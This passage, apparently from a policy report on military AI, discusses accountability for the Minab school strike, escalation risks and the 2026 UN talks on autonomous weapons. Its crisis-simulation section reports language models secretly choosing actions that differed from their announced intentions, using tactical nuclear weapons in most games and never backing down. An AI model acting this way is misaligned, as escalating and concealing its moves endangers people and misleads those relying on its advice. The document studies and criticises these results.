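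Just Security had thought that an error from a stale database fell well short of a war crime under the Rome Statute, as long as nobody in the chain knew about the school. The two conclusions differ partly because the mission accepted recklessness as sufficient and partly because they assume different facts. The case for recklessness is fairly strong if commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence, as CNN's sources say. If staff trusted a tidy list, as Bloomberg's sources say, the error looks more like negligence. Just Security also counts three impacts and says the principal had begun calling parents after the first. Anyone who learned that children were inside and could still have stopped the next missile would be in much more serious legal trouble than the analyst who mislabelled the building.

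The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's finding, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. In June President Trump had said that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose. That may well be true, and it would be a good defense against a charge of intent, but not against a finding of recklessness.

The Pentagon's own inquiry is what the Army calls a 15-6 investigation, led by a general from outside the chain of command. It can establish facts and recommend action, but Kumar argues it can't by itself meet the state's duties to prosecute and pay reparation. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military delayed a separate review of the intelligence.

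By early December 2026, there was no public report that the United States had disciplined or charged anyone over Minab. Earlier cases suggest a trial is unlikely. After American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people, the military gave 16 service members administrative punishments and arranged payments of $6,000 for each person killed, according to Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5*. The military declined to call the attack a war crime because it was unintentional. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, partly because of an outdated map, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six.

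An international trial is even less likely. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC. The court could take the case if Iran accepted its jurisdiction, but it would then need custody of American suspects. The UN Security Council could also refer the case, but the United States could veto the referral.

### What better records would change

The *Vincennes* case shows how much a log can matter. Some of the crew remembered Flight 655 descending towards the ship as if to attack, but the Aegis recordings showed that it had been climbing throughout. Without the recordings, investigators would have had little except sincere but mistaken memories. Filler argues more generally that AI systems can leave a better record than human judgement does, although somebody still has to use that evidence to hold the commander to account.

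A duty to keep logs would help most with proving recklessness, which depends on what people knew and when. For Minab, a good log would record whether a warning about old intelligence appeared, on whose screen, and what that person did next. It could also clear an operator who never had the information. The Asser Institute suggests audit trails based on blockchain, which stores records so that later changes are easy to detect, but an army could still classify the whole log.

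Logs could also make the moral crumple zone worse. Software records an officer's click to the millisecond, but not the meeting where someone cut the civilian-harm team or decided how many targets were needed for the first day. An investigator who has only the software's log will tend to blame the officer. A logging rule should therefore also cover the orders that set the pace, the test reports and the staffing decisions.

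Customary law requires states to investigate credible allegations of war crimes, and Pentagon rules require troops to report possible violations, but neither sets a firm deadline. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give its Minab report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, according to The Straits Times. But officials say the report has been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still going on, so the 30 days might not start for a long time. A deadline that ran from the date of the strike would be much harder to avoid, especially if an investigator outside the Pentagon held a copy of the logs.

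## Do these uses of AI make wars more likely or harder to control?

Governments have to ask whether military AI could cause a war that would not otherwise happen, or make an existing one harder to stop.

Some of these risks have already appeared. A faulty intelligence report written with AI nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship, armed groups fly cheap attack drones, and fast targeting has not won the war with Iran. Others are still inferences, since nobody has documented a war that began because of AI or a runaway clash between two sides' autonomous weapons.

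### Fewer soldiers at risk

A government that sends soldiers abroad expects to explain some of their deaths to voters. Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* argues that casualties, disagreements among officials and slow chains of command all restrain governments, partly by giving them time to consider alternatives. Uncrewed weapons remove some of that restraint because they put fewer soldiers at risk.

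In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that American air operations in Libya did not count as "hostilities" under the law that limits a president's power to wage war. One reason it gave was that US forces faced little risk of casualties. Those operations used both piloted aircraft and remotely piloted drones, so a weapon can help a president avoid that limit even without AI, as long as it keeps the attacker's own people out of danger. Uncrewed wingmen in human-machine teams and autonomous weapons can both do that.

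The most direct study is *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation from RAND, an American research organisation. It uses a game-theoretic model of major powers confronting each other over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the chance of winning, lowering the economic cost or raising the political benefit of fighting. Each effect is small, and none is guaranteed. The dissertation also tested Russian public support for a hypothetical intervention and found that using robots made no significant difference, while moral arguments made the most difference. This is some evidence against the common argument that people will support war more readily if robots reduce casualties, but it comes from one scenario in a country where public opinion constrains the government less than in most democracies.

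Uncrewed weapons can also make it easier to hold back. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate when no American had died. It would have been much harder to call off the strike if a pilot had been killed.

A large war can still hurt leaders politically, even when machines do some of the fighting. Trump and Vice President Vance have acknowledged that the war with Iran probably contributed to Republican losses in the November midterm elections, as O'Connor reports in the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). So machines seem to lower the threshold for limited strikes, but for major wars this remains mostly a theoretical prediction.

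### If the other side delegates first

Suppose two rival armies, A and B, each choose between keeping human approval for every attack and letting their weapons select targets. Each cell shows how good the outcome is for A, then for B, using invented numbers where higher is better.

| | B keeps human approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human approval | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

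If B keeps human approval, A does better by delegating (4 instead of 3). If B delegates, A still does better by delegating (2 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both delegate and get 2, although each would get 3 if both kept human approval. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The table leaves out the harm delegation can do to the army that delegates. Its weapons may attack its own troops, be wasted on decoys or start a fight its government didn't want. Call this harm *c* and subtract it from the score of any army that delegates. If *c* is below 1, both armies still delegate. If it is above 2, each does better by keeping human approval, whatever the other does.

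Between 1 and 2, each army does best by copying its rival. Take *c* = 1.5, and let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B will delegate. A should keep human approval if

3(1 − *p*) > 2.5(1 − *p*) + 0.5*p*, so *p* < 0.5

In this range, reassurance works, because each army will keep people in charge if it trusts the other to do the same, and will delegate to machines if it doesn't. But reassurance is hard to provide, because the difference between human control and delegation may be one software setting that no inspector can see from outside.

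How much an army gains or loses by delegating to software depends on the battlefield. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to help defend the island because they would have to finish their missions where communications are impossible. But an army gains little from delegating to software that misses camouflaged targets, as Ukrainian software reportedly did in early 2026.

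Some restraint makes sense even if a rival refuses to join in. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop exercise about uncrewed ships and aircraft meeting Chinese ones. According to Breaking Defense, the experts who took part concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols even if China rejects them or agrees and then cheats. Rules for avoiding collisions sacrifice little military advantage, so this conclusion doesn't show that an army should give up autonomous targeting even if its rivals don't.

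The pressure to keep up with a faster enemy applies most directly to autonomous weapons, but human-machine teams can also give in to it gradually, for example by cutting a ten-minute review to one minute. Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies wargames at Stanford, fears that the American promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons could similarly erode as Russia and China automate their own command systems, according to Futurism.

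Officials and analysts do use the arms-race argument, but it is harder to show that any army has stopped requiring human approval because its rival did. For example, jamming alone gave Russia and Ukraine a strong reason to test autonomous drones.

### Clashes that nobody ordered

Two navies might operate uncrewed patrol boats in the same strait. One navy's boats are programmed to fire warning shots at anything that comes within 500 metres. The other navy's boats are programmed to treat any shot as an attack and return fire. Each rule may look reasonable to the people who wrote it, but the navies can't test their software against each other's because both keep their code secret. The boats could start sinking each other before either headquarters knows they have met.

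The usual analogy is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to the US market regulators' report, a fund's automated program began selling $4.1 billion worth of futures, contracts whose value followed American share prices. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, while other buyers withdrew. Share indices that were already down for the day dropped another 5 to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. No one intended the crash, and most of the programs were working as designed.

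War is more dangerous than this market crash in two respects. A futures exchange helped end the crash by halting trading for five seconds, but no outside authority can pause both sides' weapons. The exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, whereas the sinking of a ship cannot be undone.

The analogy with trading programs exaggerates the danger in other respects. Trading programs can act thousands of times a second, while boats and drones take minutes or hours to reach each other and eventually run out of ammunition. They are also not all connected to each other in the way that trading programs are connected through a market. A local clash may well be over before anyone can stop it, but escalating beyond it would usually require new orders.

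*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame of a conventional conflict in which militaries used AI and autonomous systems widely. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces, and some used that choice to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to escalation that the players had not intended.

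Signalling in this way is like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken: it shows commitment but makes it harder to back down. The researchers thought machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. They also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because an attacker knows killing a crew would provoke a stronger response.

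RAND's was a single exploratory game, played before language models became common, so it shows that escalation can happen this way but not how often. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled experiment from 2023. Researchers randomly varied what players knew about a rival power's AI capability and found no observable effect on the strategies they chose. Players kept combining diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools. The results are compatible because the CSIS games tested how people respond to a rival that has AI, while the accident in RAND's game came from the speed of the machines.

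James Johnson, who writes on AI and nuclear strategy, wrote a fictional scenario for the European Leadership Network in which Chinese drones out of contact with their commanders attack an American aircraft carrier near Taiwan without a human decision. The United States then bombs a naval base that houses China's nuclear submarines, and China eventually sets off a nuclear explosion high above the Pacific. The scenario illustrates well how an attack by autonomous weapons could lead to nuclear use, but it is not evidence that it would. After the first attack, every major step depends on leaders choosing to escalate.

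In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND include accidents among the six. They argue that AI is still unlikely to cause a major war because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight and crisis hotlines limit the damage. This argument is persuasive for a single collision between drones, but less reassuring if the leaders who must calm the crisis are also getting bad information.

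### Bad advice in a crisis

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Forces began planning to intercept the ship. The report, prepared with the help of AI, was wrong, according to Lillis and Cohen's CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that an analyst had misidentified the cargo and that CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources.

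The error went into a report that people then read as intelligence, which makes it a risk of human-machine teams. This risk can arise well outside the targeting cycle. In this case, no autonomous weapon was involved and the AI did not propose a missile target.

The headline of Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) includes the phrase "Almost started a war", which is probably too strong. In 1993 the United States wrongly insisted that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking chemical-weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no war. So intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake without AI, and governments could contain it. But boarding a ship by force during a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection. AI also lets analysts produce many more reports for others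 to check.

### What the crisis simulations found

Several researchers have tested what language models recommend in a crisis. The most dramatic results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that model.

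Both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95% of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident raised an already extreme choice to the maximum.

The models also had eight options for backing down, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. They sometimes reduced the violence, but none of them ever chose one of these options, even when losing.

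Deadlines seemed to make nuclear use much more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a time limit. Payne acknowledges that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios could explain part of the difference.

The models in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, seem much less prone to escalation. CSIS and the company Scale AI tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by international-relations experts, varying the wording and the country making the decision, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 8% to 23% of the time, and most of those choices were threats.

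Much of the gap may come from what each study counts. If a model makes a nuclear threat in 15% of its decisions, and its decisions are independent, the chance of at least one threat in 15 turns is

1 − 0.85¹⁵ ≈ 91%

Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so even a model with a fairly low chance of making a nuclear threat on each turn would make one in most games. This assumes that the turns are independent, but one side's threat tends to provoke another. Payne's lowest nuclear category is also broader, because it includes alerts and posturing.

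When the benchmark's researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, with the options in a different order each time, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese instead of English. A 2025 benchmark from the CSIS team had already found that models' foreign-policy advice differed widely and depended on the country they were advising. Such unstable answers are weak evidence that a model consistently favors escalation, but they are a good reason not to rely on it in a crisis.

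### Would leaders follow?

None of this shows what a real leader would do. Payne's models played presidents, but in a real crisis a language model would more likely summarise intelligence or draft options for people who fear for their families and have other advisers. The game also rewarded winning, and most matches ended in a knockout, which a nuclear strike could deliver. Nobody dies in a simulation, and a model trained on decades of strategy books and thrillers may continue the story in the expected way. Newer versions of the models exist and may behave differently.

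In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave 107 national-security experts and several language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts'. This comparison with people helps a little, but experts in a wargame don't face real consequences either. *When the world's at stake*, published by War on the Rocks, argues that researchers need to calibrate AI players and run carefully controlled games at scale before the results count as more than anecdote.

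A more useful experiment would measure how AI advice affects people. Researchers could give several hundred officers the same crisis scenario, some without AI, some with a cautious AI adviser and some with an aggressive one, and compare their decisions. If the aggressive adviser changed few officers' minds, the findings about models recommending nuclear strikes would matter much less, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that some officers would be swayed.

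Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* therefore argues that AI won't start a nuclear war any time soon. That is probably right if it means that AI won't launch missiles by itself. But a promise that a human will make the final decision doesn't cover the briefing that person reads beforehand, and the false report about the Chinese ship was that kind of document.

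### Speed and success in Iran

Nearly nine months after US forces used Maven to help hit more than 1,000 targets in a day, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and fear kept most oil tankers out of the Strait of Hormuz. In March, Admiral Cooper had praised AI for helping leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. In July, he reportedly told the White House that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted".

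Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He argues that targeting systems help staff find as many valuable targets as possible but don't address whether hitting them will achieve the war's aims. Commanders can count strikes daily, but a change in Iran's policy may take months or never happen.

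Speed was never meant to answer Feldstein's question, and its best defence is that destroying a missile launcher before it fires can save lives whether or not the war makes strategic sense. Speed and numbers may also deter attacks. In the Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026), Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, describes a plan to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" that would hold up a Chinese invasion for a month while other forces arrive. If China believes this would work, it may never invade. But this benefit is very hard to measure, because a war that deterrence prevents looks the same as a war that nobody was going to start.

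Strategic air power had this problem before AI. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, treats Iran as one more failure of strategic air power, and American bombers also ran short of worthwhile targets in Korea in the 1950s. Nobody can show that a slower campaign in Iran would have done better.

Feldstein's criticism is still convincing as a warning about expectations. The war shows that very fast targeting can fail to bring victory. His claim that leaders mistook fast targeting for victory is an interpretation, though a plausible one. If he is right, the danger goes beyond Iran, because a government that expects software to give it a quick win has one more reason to start a war. A commander who runs out of good targets may also be tempted to approve worse ones, although no public evidence shows that this happened in Iran.

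Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one will check the results afterwards, not that a machine might decide instead of a person. An army that counts only its strikes will learn to strike more without learning which strikes achieved anything.

### Armed groups and massacres

Armed groups already use cheap drones. In January 2018, 13 home-made ones attacked two Russian bases in Syria, using satellite navigation to reach coordinates loaded in advance. They did not choose their own targets, and there is still no well-documented case of an armed group using drones that do. But the parts for such drones are easy to get, as Russia's attack drones show, and recognition software is easier to copy than a missile.

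Autonomous targeting would add little for many armed groups, because a piloted drone can already hit a passing car and a programmed one can hit a building. Jamming or a shortage of pilots could change that.

Some researchers worry more about repressive governments, because mass killing has usually needed many people's cooperation. One scholar estimates that about 200,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Soldiers sometimes refuse, as in Manila in 1986, when marines sent by President Marcos stopped in front of a crowd of protesters and did not fire. But refusal does not always prevent killing. In 1989 a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and other units went in and killed hundreds of people, possibly many more.

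Autonomous weapons could reduce the number of people who have to agree to an attack. If one person can prepare and launch 50 drones a day, twenty people could launch 1,000 without having to look at a victim. With piloted drones, a pilot would have to carry out each attack while watching through the camera. A human-machine team still needs those pilots, but decision-support software can help a small police staff compile a list of thousands of opponents, which once required a large network of informers.

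No government is known to have carried out a massacre with autonomous weapons. Governments that want to kill civilians already have artillery, and small drones have trouble reaching people indoors. People also have to build, store and launch the drones, and any of those people might refuse or reveal the plan. But poor target recognition would be much less of an obstacle to a massacre than it is to a lawful army, which has to tell fighters from civilians. An attacker who wants to kill everybody in a district needs only software that can detect people, which is already cheap and common.

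## What rules apply, and what human control do they require?

Rules about targeting software matter more to armies that intend to obey the law than to governments bent on massacre, which no such rule will stop. At the end of 2026, the law permits a good deal. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, and no general rule of international law requires a person to approve each attack.

### What the law already demands

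The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions bind everyone who plans an attack, whatever the weapon. The hardest to apply to autonomous weapons is the duty to verify targets, in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari divides this duty into four tasks. A person or machine must gather information about the target, judge how reliable it is, decide whether the law allows an attack on that kind of object, and confirm that the object detected is of that kind. For example, knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't establish whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or a civilian van.

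When an officer picks the target, people can finish all four tasks before launch. With the radar-hunting Harpy, people decide in advance that enemy air-defence radars are lawful targets, store the radars' signals and set how closely a detected signal must match them. The weapon does the rest, so software carries out part of a duty that the law still places only on people.

Sari sees three ways to handle the checks that remain after launch. The weapon could hand control back to an operator, which is slow and needs a radio link. It could make the legal assessment itself, but current systems are widely thought to be unable to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Or it could break off whenever the attack might harm civilians or their property. This last option is the easiest to build, but a farmer's shed beside a tank would be enough to stop an attack on the tank, and the software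 would still have to recognise the shed.

The ICRC wants people to make all of these legal judgements before they activate a weapon, so it asks for strict limits on where and when the weapons operate. Sari objects that reserving every legal judgement to people would make all autonomous weapons unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw. The objection is strong for a drone that hunts trucks but weaker for a ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea, because the commander can be fairly sure in advance that anything the gun hits will be a lawful target.

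Article 36 of the same protocol also requires member states to determine, before using a new weapon, whether it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol, though the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. The state that wants the weapon conducts the review and need not publish the result. Only a minority of states are known to have a regular review procedure.

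The law sets no maximum search time or area, no acceptable error rate and no list of permitted targets. Two commanders can therefore send the same drone over the same town, one for ten minutes and the other for a day, and both can claim to have taken every feasible precaution.

### What the expert group agreed

Governments have tried to fill part of this gap through the CCW's expert group. In the night of 4 to 5 September, the group reached consensus on a non-binding report containing "elements" that a future agreement might use. Liu (2026), in *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas*, had reported just before the group's final session that observers doubted it would do so.

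The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS would forbid some uses outright, above all the use of a weapon whose effects the attackers cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Other autonomous weapons would remain permitted, subject to control measures, testing, training and legal review. Most of the bans restate existing law, but they apply it to autonomous weapons in terms that 128 states could accept.

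Negotiators changed the text considerably before adopting it. The table shows the December draft alongside the changes that Human Rights Watch listed after the session and those that the chair explained to delegates on 3 September, as recorded in a United Nations transcript.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | What happened in September |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in designing and developing weapons, as well as in using them | References to design and development came out |
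| Which law applies | International law, "in particular" humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | The reference came out |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Not included; in the chair's text by June 2026 | All four came out |
| Making and transferring weapons that cannot comply | States "shall refrain" from it | The chair dropped the paragraph |

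Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Austria complained more diplomatically, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that a few delegations had proposed last-minute changes, some of them fundamental.

The chair had a drafting reason for dropping the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" might have turned existing duties into advice. Some delegations also made a reasonable case against words like "predictable", saying they had no agreed meaning in humanitarian law. In another United Nations transcript, one delegation pointed out that these words have separate technical meanings and suggested that a weapon needs to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. These objections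 were a better reason to define the words than to delete them.

Deleting the predictability requirement matters less for users than for engineers and buyers. Users are already banned from using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, which is much the same obligation, since a commander can hardly anticipate the effects of an unpredictable weapon. A predictability requirement would also have applied to engineers and buyers, years before an officer had to work out in a hurry what the weapon might do. Traceability would have helped afterwards, because investigators need a record of why the software selected a bus as a target.

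The text no longer refers to ethics, so it also offers no support for the argument that a machine's decision to kill is wrong even when it is lawful. Its legal scope is now limited to humanitarian law, which means it does not cover police use of these weapons. The ICRC had warned that weapons built to attack people could spread from armies to police forces, which human rights law allows to use force only as a last resort.

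### The control measures

The elements are most useful where they turn "control" into settings an officer can enter. The December draft lists four such settings: types of target, duration, area and number of engagements. It also includes requirements on deactivation and on software that changes itself.

**Types of target.** The draft would restrict the weapons' targets to military objects. The summer draft did not include the ICRC's two stricter limits, which would ban targeting people and allow only targets that are military objectives by nature. Without these limits, a state can load a target profile for "person" and argue that using it complies with general law.

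**Time and area.** These limits work together. Suppose a weapon searches four square kilometres for two hours and comes across 40 civilian vehicles, and its software has a 1% chance of taking each one for a target. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

Halving both the search area and the search time would expose it to about 10 vehicles and lower the chance to about 10%, even though the software is no better. A shorter search also leaves less time for circumstances to change, such as a school bus arriving.

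**Limiting the number of engagements** caps the damage a software flaw can cause. If a gun may fire at three targets before someone has to authorise more, it can attack at most three wrong targets before that check. A drone that explodes on impact can attack only once, so a limit per weapon has no effect. The limit would have to cover the whole launch, because otherwise an army could release 500 drones and each would still comply.

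By the final week, the chair's text no longer included this item. In a United Nations transcript of the debate, the ICRC said that Portugal, Ireland and Egypt wanted the item restored, and supported them. Human Rights Watch's account of the cuts doesn't mention it. The item belongs in the text because it is the only one of the four limits that still holds when the software is wrong about everything it detects.

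**Changes to the mission.** The system must not significantly alter its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the flight. Otherwise, an officer could approve a search for rocket launchers over one valley, and the system could instead search for a different target over the next valley. Turkey stated on record that the rule still allows a weapon to act within parameters that a person has already authorised.

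The draft requires that people be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon contain a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it. Because of the "or", a drone with no radio link can meet this requirement with a timer, even though nobody could call it back if children walked up to the target.

The draft also requires a responsible chain of command, "including ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari says this phrase could mean either that a person must answer for the legal assessment or that a person must carry it out. He thinks only the first meaning is workable, for the same reason that he rejects the ICRC's view of activation.

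None of these measures includes a specific figure. The ICRC concedes this but argues that the measures reflect what armies already do and are therefore a minimum that no state should treat as optional. Canada disagreed, saying that the measures should depend on the context and are not existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh feared that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional. That fear looks justified, because a state could announce a limit of 300 square kilometres and three days and say it had applied the measure. Other states would then have to argue that the weapon's effects could not be anticipated on that scale.

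### Control without approval

The expert group argued about word order. Earlier drafts used the phrase "human judgement and control", but by September this had become "control and human judgement". Israel, the United Kingdom and Singapore welcomed the change. Israel explained that the old phrase could lead people to think a human had to control the system throughout its operation. In its view, people can exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to switch it on.

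Portugal replied that control must be inherently human. The British delegate accepted the concern but said human control is only one part of what may be needed, because technical limits on the weapon also control it.

Singapore objected to another proposal, which would have required people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". It gave the example of air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. This is a good argument for an exception, but not for rejecting the whole requirement. A rule could exempt defence against incoming missiles and still require a working link to a drone that circles over a town for an hour.

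Even the ICRC said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. So the elements do not require a human in the loop, and they don't always require one on the loop. An officer may have exercised enough control without seeing any target if they understand the weapon, send it to a small and suitable area for a short time, and can expect lawful results.

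### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The experts left the next step to the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign organisations asked for a mandate to finish a protocol within one year.

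States agreed to two more years of expert work to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, AP reports. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Negotiating a protocol would have meant that states had already agreed there should be one. Instead, the group will only recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take, as Anews reports. It could recommend a binding protocol, a set of guidelines or, if the members cannot agree, nothing.

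Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. She has a point, because this mandate is for an instrument, while the earlier ones were for elements. But Russia and the United States can each still block a binding result, and the new mandate gives them no reason not to.

Support for a treaty is wide and growing. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of that treaty's parties. By the end of the November conference, the count had passed 95, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, that called for negotiating an instrument. A year earlier, 156 had supported a milder resolution that asked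 states to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

Such resolutions are not binding, and the CCW decides by consensus, so one government can block a treaty there even if all 163 support it. The General Assembly could instead start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, also negotiated outside the CCW, did better, and for years even some countries that had not joined reduced their use of mines. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would leave it because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would probably still discourage some sales and embarrass some users, but it would do little to protect people in Zaporizhzhia.

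### Why governments disagree

The United States and Russia both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The United States also wanted flexibility in how people exercise judgement, and has argued that autonomy can spare civilians. In 2024 it told the UN that definitions based on levels of autonomy or technical criteria might become obsolete as the technology advanced. That is a good reason to avoid writing a type of neural network into a treaty, for example, but it doesn't count against limits on area, time or targets, which mean the same thing whatever computer the weapon uses.

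Russia told the November conference's preparatory committee that humanitarian law already applies in full and that it saw no convincing case for extra restrictions. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. It also opposes moving the talks to another forum, where it would have no veto. The strike on a petrol station in July casts some doubt on Russia's assurance that existing law is enough, although a government that ignores existing law might ignore a protocol too.

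China's position is less clear. It supports developing rules step by step within the CCW and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate. In 2022 it proposed banning only weapons that combine several features, including being impossible to stop once activated and evolving by learning on their own. Hardly any army wants such a weapon, so China can favour a ban in principle while barely restricting its own programmes.

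Israel's main concern in September was that the text should refer only to humanitarian law, because a broader phrase might bring in obligations from other areas of law. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), Lex International, a group that funds work on the issue, lists India, the United States, Russia and Israel among the key opponents of negotiations. Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2, said that the expert group's work should not become the basis of a binding instrument and that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data.

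Austria argued for negotiations, saying that further talks without a clear goal would settle nothing and that leaving the matter to each country would produce differing interpretations. The ICRC adds that weapons aimed at people may spread to armed groups and criminals. Brazil's ambassador complained to AP that technology is moving faster than diplomacy. The United Kingdom took a middle position. It wanted to preserve the consensus and keep the work in the CCW without committing itself to a treaty.

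The patchwork argument seems the best of these. Armies that fight together already need to know what their allies' weapons may do, and a shared limit on search time or area would help them even if Russia ignored it. Such a limit would also give a court or a parliament a standard to apply after something went wrong.

### American policy

The United States has stricter rules for itself than it would accept in international talks in Geneva. Directive 3000.09 (reproduced with commentary in CNAS, 2023) covers the design and development of autonomous weapons as well as their use. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not say that a human must approve each target, and American officials have long said that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation.

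Senior Pentagon officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the forces receive it. Reviewers look for evidence from realistic tests, training for operators, safeguards against tampering, a legal review, and a design that keeps the weapon within its limits of time and area. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

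Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised weapons that defend ships, bases and vehicles against sudden or massive attacks, provided they don't select people as targets. These exemptions make sense for a gun like the Phalanx. They would make less sense for a drone that counts as semi-autonomous only because its users promise to choose the target, so it matters that the rules also cover weapons that can operate both semi-autonomously and autonomously.

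The directive is a policy, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days. That put the deadline in September, but no new version appears to be public. A proposed Autonomous Warfare Command could collect test results and error reports that might otherwise stay in separate services, though it would also have a strong interest in seeing its weapons used.

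The first things to check in a new directive are whether it keeps the two senior approvals and how wide its exemptions are. A change to either would affect more weapons than a rewording of "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that already gives the Pentagon wide discretion.

### Limits set by suppliers

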